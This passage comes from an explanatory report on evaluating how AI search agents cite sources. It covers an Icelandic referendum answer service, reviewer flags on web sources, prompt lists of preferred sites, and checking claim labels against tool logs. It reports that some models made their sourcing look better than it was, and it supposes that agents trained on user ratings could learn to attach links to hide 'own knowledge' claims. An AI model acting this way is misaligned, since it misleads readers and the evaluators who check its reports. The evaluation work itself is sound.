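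The flags in the last row aren't directly comparable, because reviewers could flag an archive article only for being outdated and a web page only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant. Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness. Two reviewers flagged a source in the same answer only six times, so most flags are one student's opinion. Reviewers could also see which answers came from the web.

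Even so, the numbers give a rough idea of the trade-off between coverage and trust. About 65% of web answers had no flagged source, and 93% of those answered the question, so around 60% of all web answers did both. The archive answered at most 48.5% of the questions, so the web would still have covered more even if the service had discarded every web answer with a flagged source.

Without reviewers, however, the service couldn't discard those answers. Roughly 31% of web answers addressed the question but cited at least one source that a reviewer rejected. Readers would have trouble spotting them, because they didn't differ significantly from the other web answers in how well they read or kept to the subject. An official service that answers questions before a referendum may reasonably prefer to leave more questions unanswered.

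The archive's coverage was low partly because nobody had updated it since 2013, so it could hardly help explain a debate from 2026. A current archive would cover more questions, but experts would need to maintain it. It would also give whoever chooses the articles more influence over what citizens read, a drawback that Einarsson and colleagues take seriously in a state-funded service.

A milder remedy is to give the agent a list of preferred websites but let it use others. The web version already had such a list, along with instructions to prefer primary sources and avoid blogs and opinion columns. In a separate test, 21% of citations went to listed sites with this guidance, compared with 12% without it. The prompt therefore gave the operator little control over which sites the agent cited, although unlisted sites can also be trustworthy. A search filter that returns only approved sites would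 enforce the list, but it would bring back the problem of coverage.

Asking for primary sources in the prompt didn't always work either. Reviewers explained 77 of their flags on web pages, and in 15 of those they objected that the answer cited a secondary report when a primary source was available.

The model's choice of sources also changed between tests for no obvious reason. In the 287 web answers in the main experiment, it never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In the separate test, it cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The researchers used the same model and search tool in both, but they ran the separate test a few days apart from the main experiment and collected the citations in a different format. An evaluator who changes an instruction should therefore run both versions at the same time and in the same format, and repeat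 the comparison.

### Asking the agent to label its claims

An agent can also label each claim as coming from a primary source, a secondary source or its own knowledge. A label adds only a few words and leaves the agent free to use any source. It may also inform more readers than a link does, because they can see it without clicking. But labels help only if they are true, and falsely labeling a claim as coming from a primary source is worse than leaving it unlabeled.

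The finance prompt of Gao and colleagues requires something similar, since the agent must name secondary sources and mark unverified estimates. Their score covers whole answers, however, so it doesn't show how often these labels matched what the agent had retrieved. An evaluator can check that against the tool log. For the question about German growth, the comparison might look like this:

| Agent's label for "0.8%" | What the tool log shows | Result |
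|---|---|---|
| Primary source | The agent opened the April table, which gives 0.8% | The label fits |
| Primary source | The table appeared in the search results, but the agent opened only the Reuters story | The label is false |
| Secondary source | The agent opened the Reuters story | The label fits |
| Own knowledge | No page or excerpt gave the figure | The label fits |
| Own knowledge | The agent had already opened a page with the figure | The log can't settle it |

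In the last case, a closed-book run or an altered page could help, but both are too slow to use on every answer.

Agents may claim too many primary sources. Abbas and colleagues, the EBU, and Jiao and colleagues all found models that made their sourcing look better than it was. Most of those models were small or have since been replaced, so an evaluator should test current agents' source labels directly.

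Software can supply part of the label by using the log to mark beside each link whether the agent opened the page. The agent would then only have to judge whether the page is primary for that claim, and a second model could check this judgement. Einarsson and colleagues suggest a similar check, in which a language model uses explicit criteria to assess each cited page before the reader sees the answer. Such a check would add a second round of processing to every question.

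Labels could also backfire if developers train agents on users' ratings. If users give lower ratings to claims marked "own knowledge", an agent may learn to avoid the label by finding a link for a claim that came from its own knowledge. Developers should reward the agent when its labels match the log, whatever kind of source they name.
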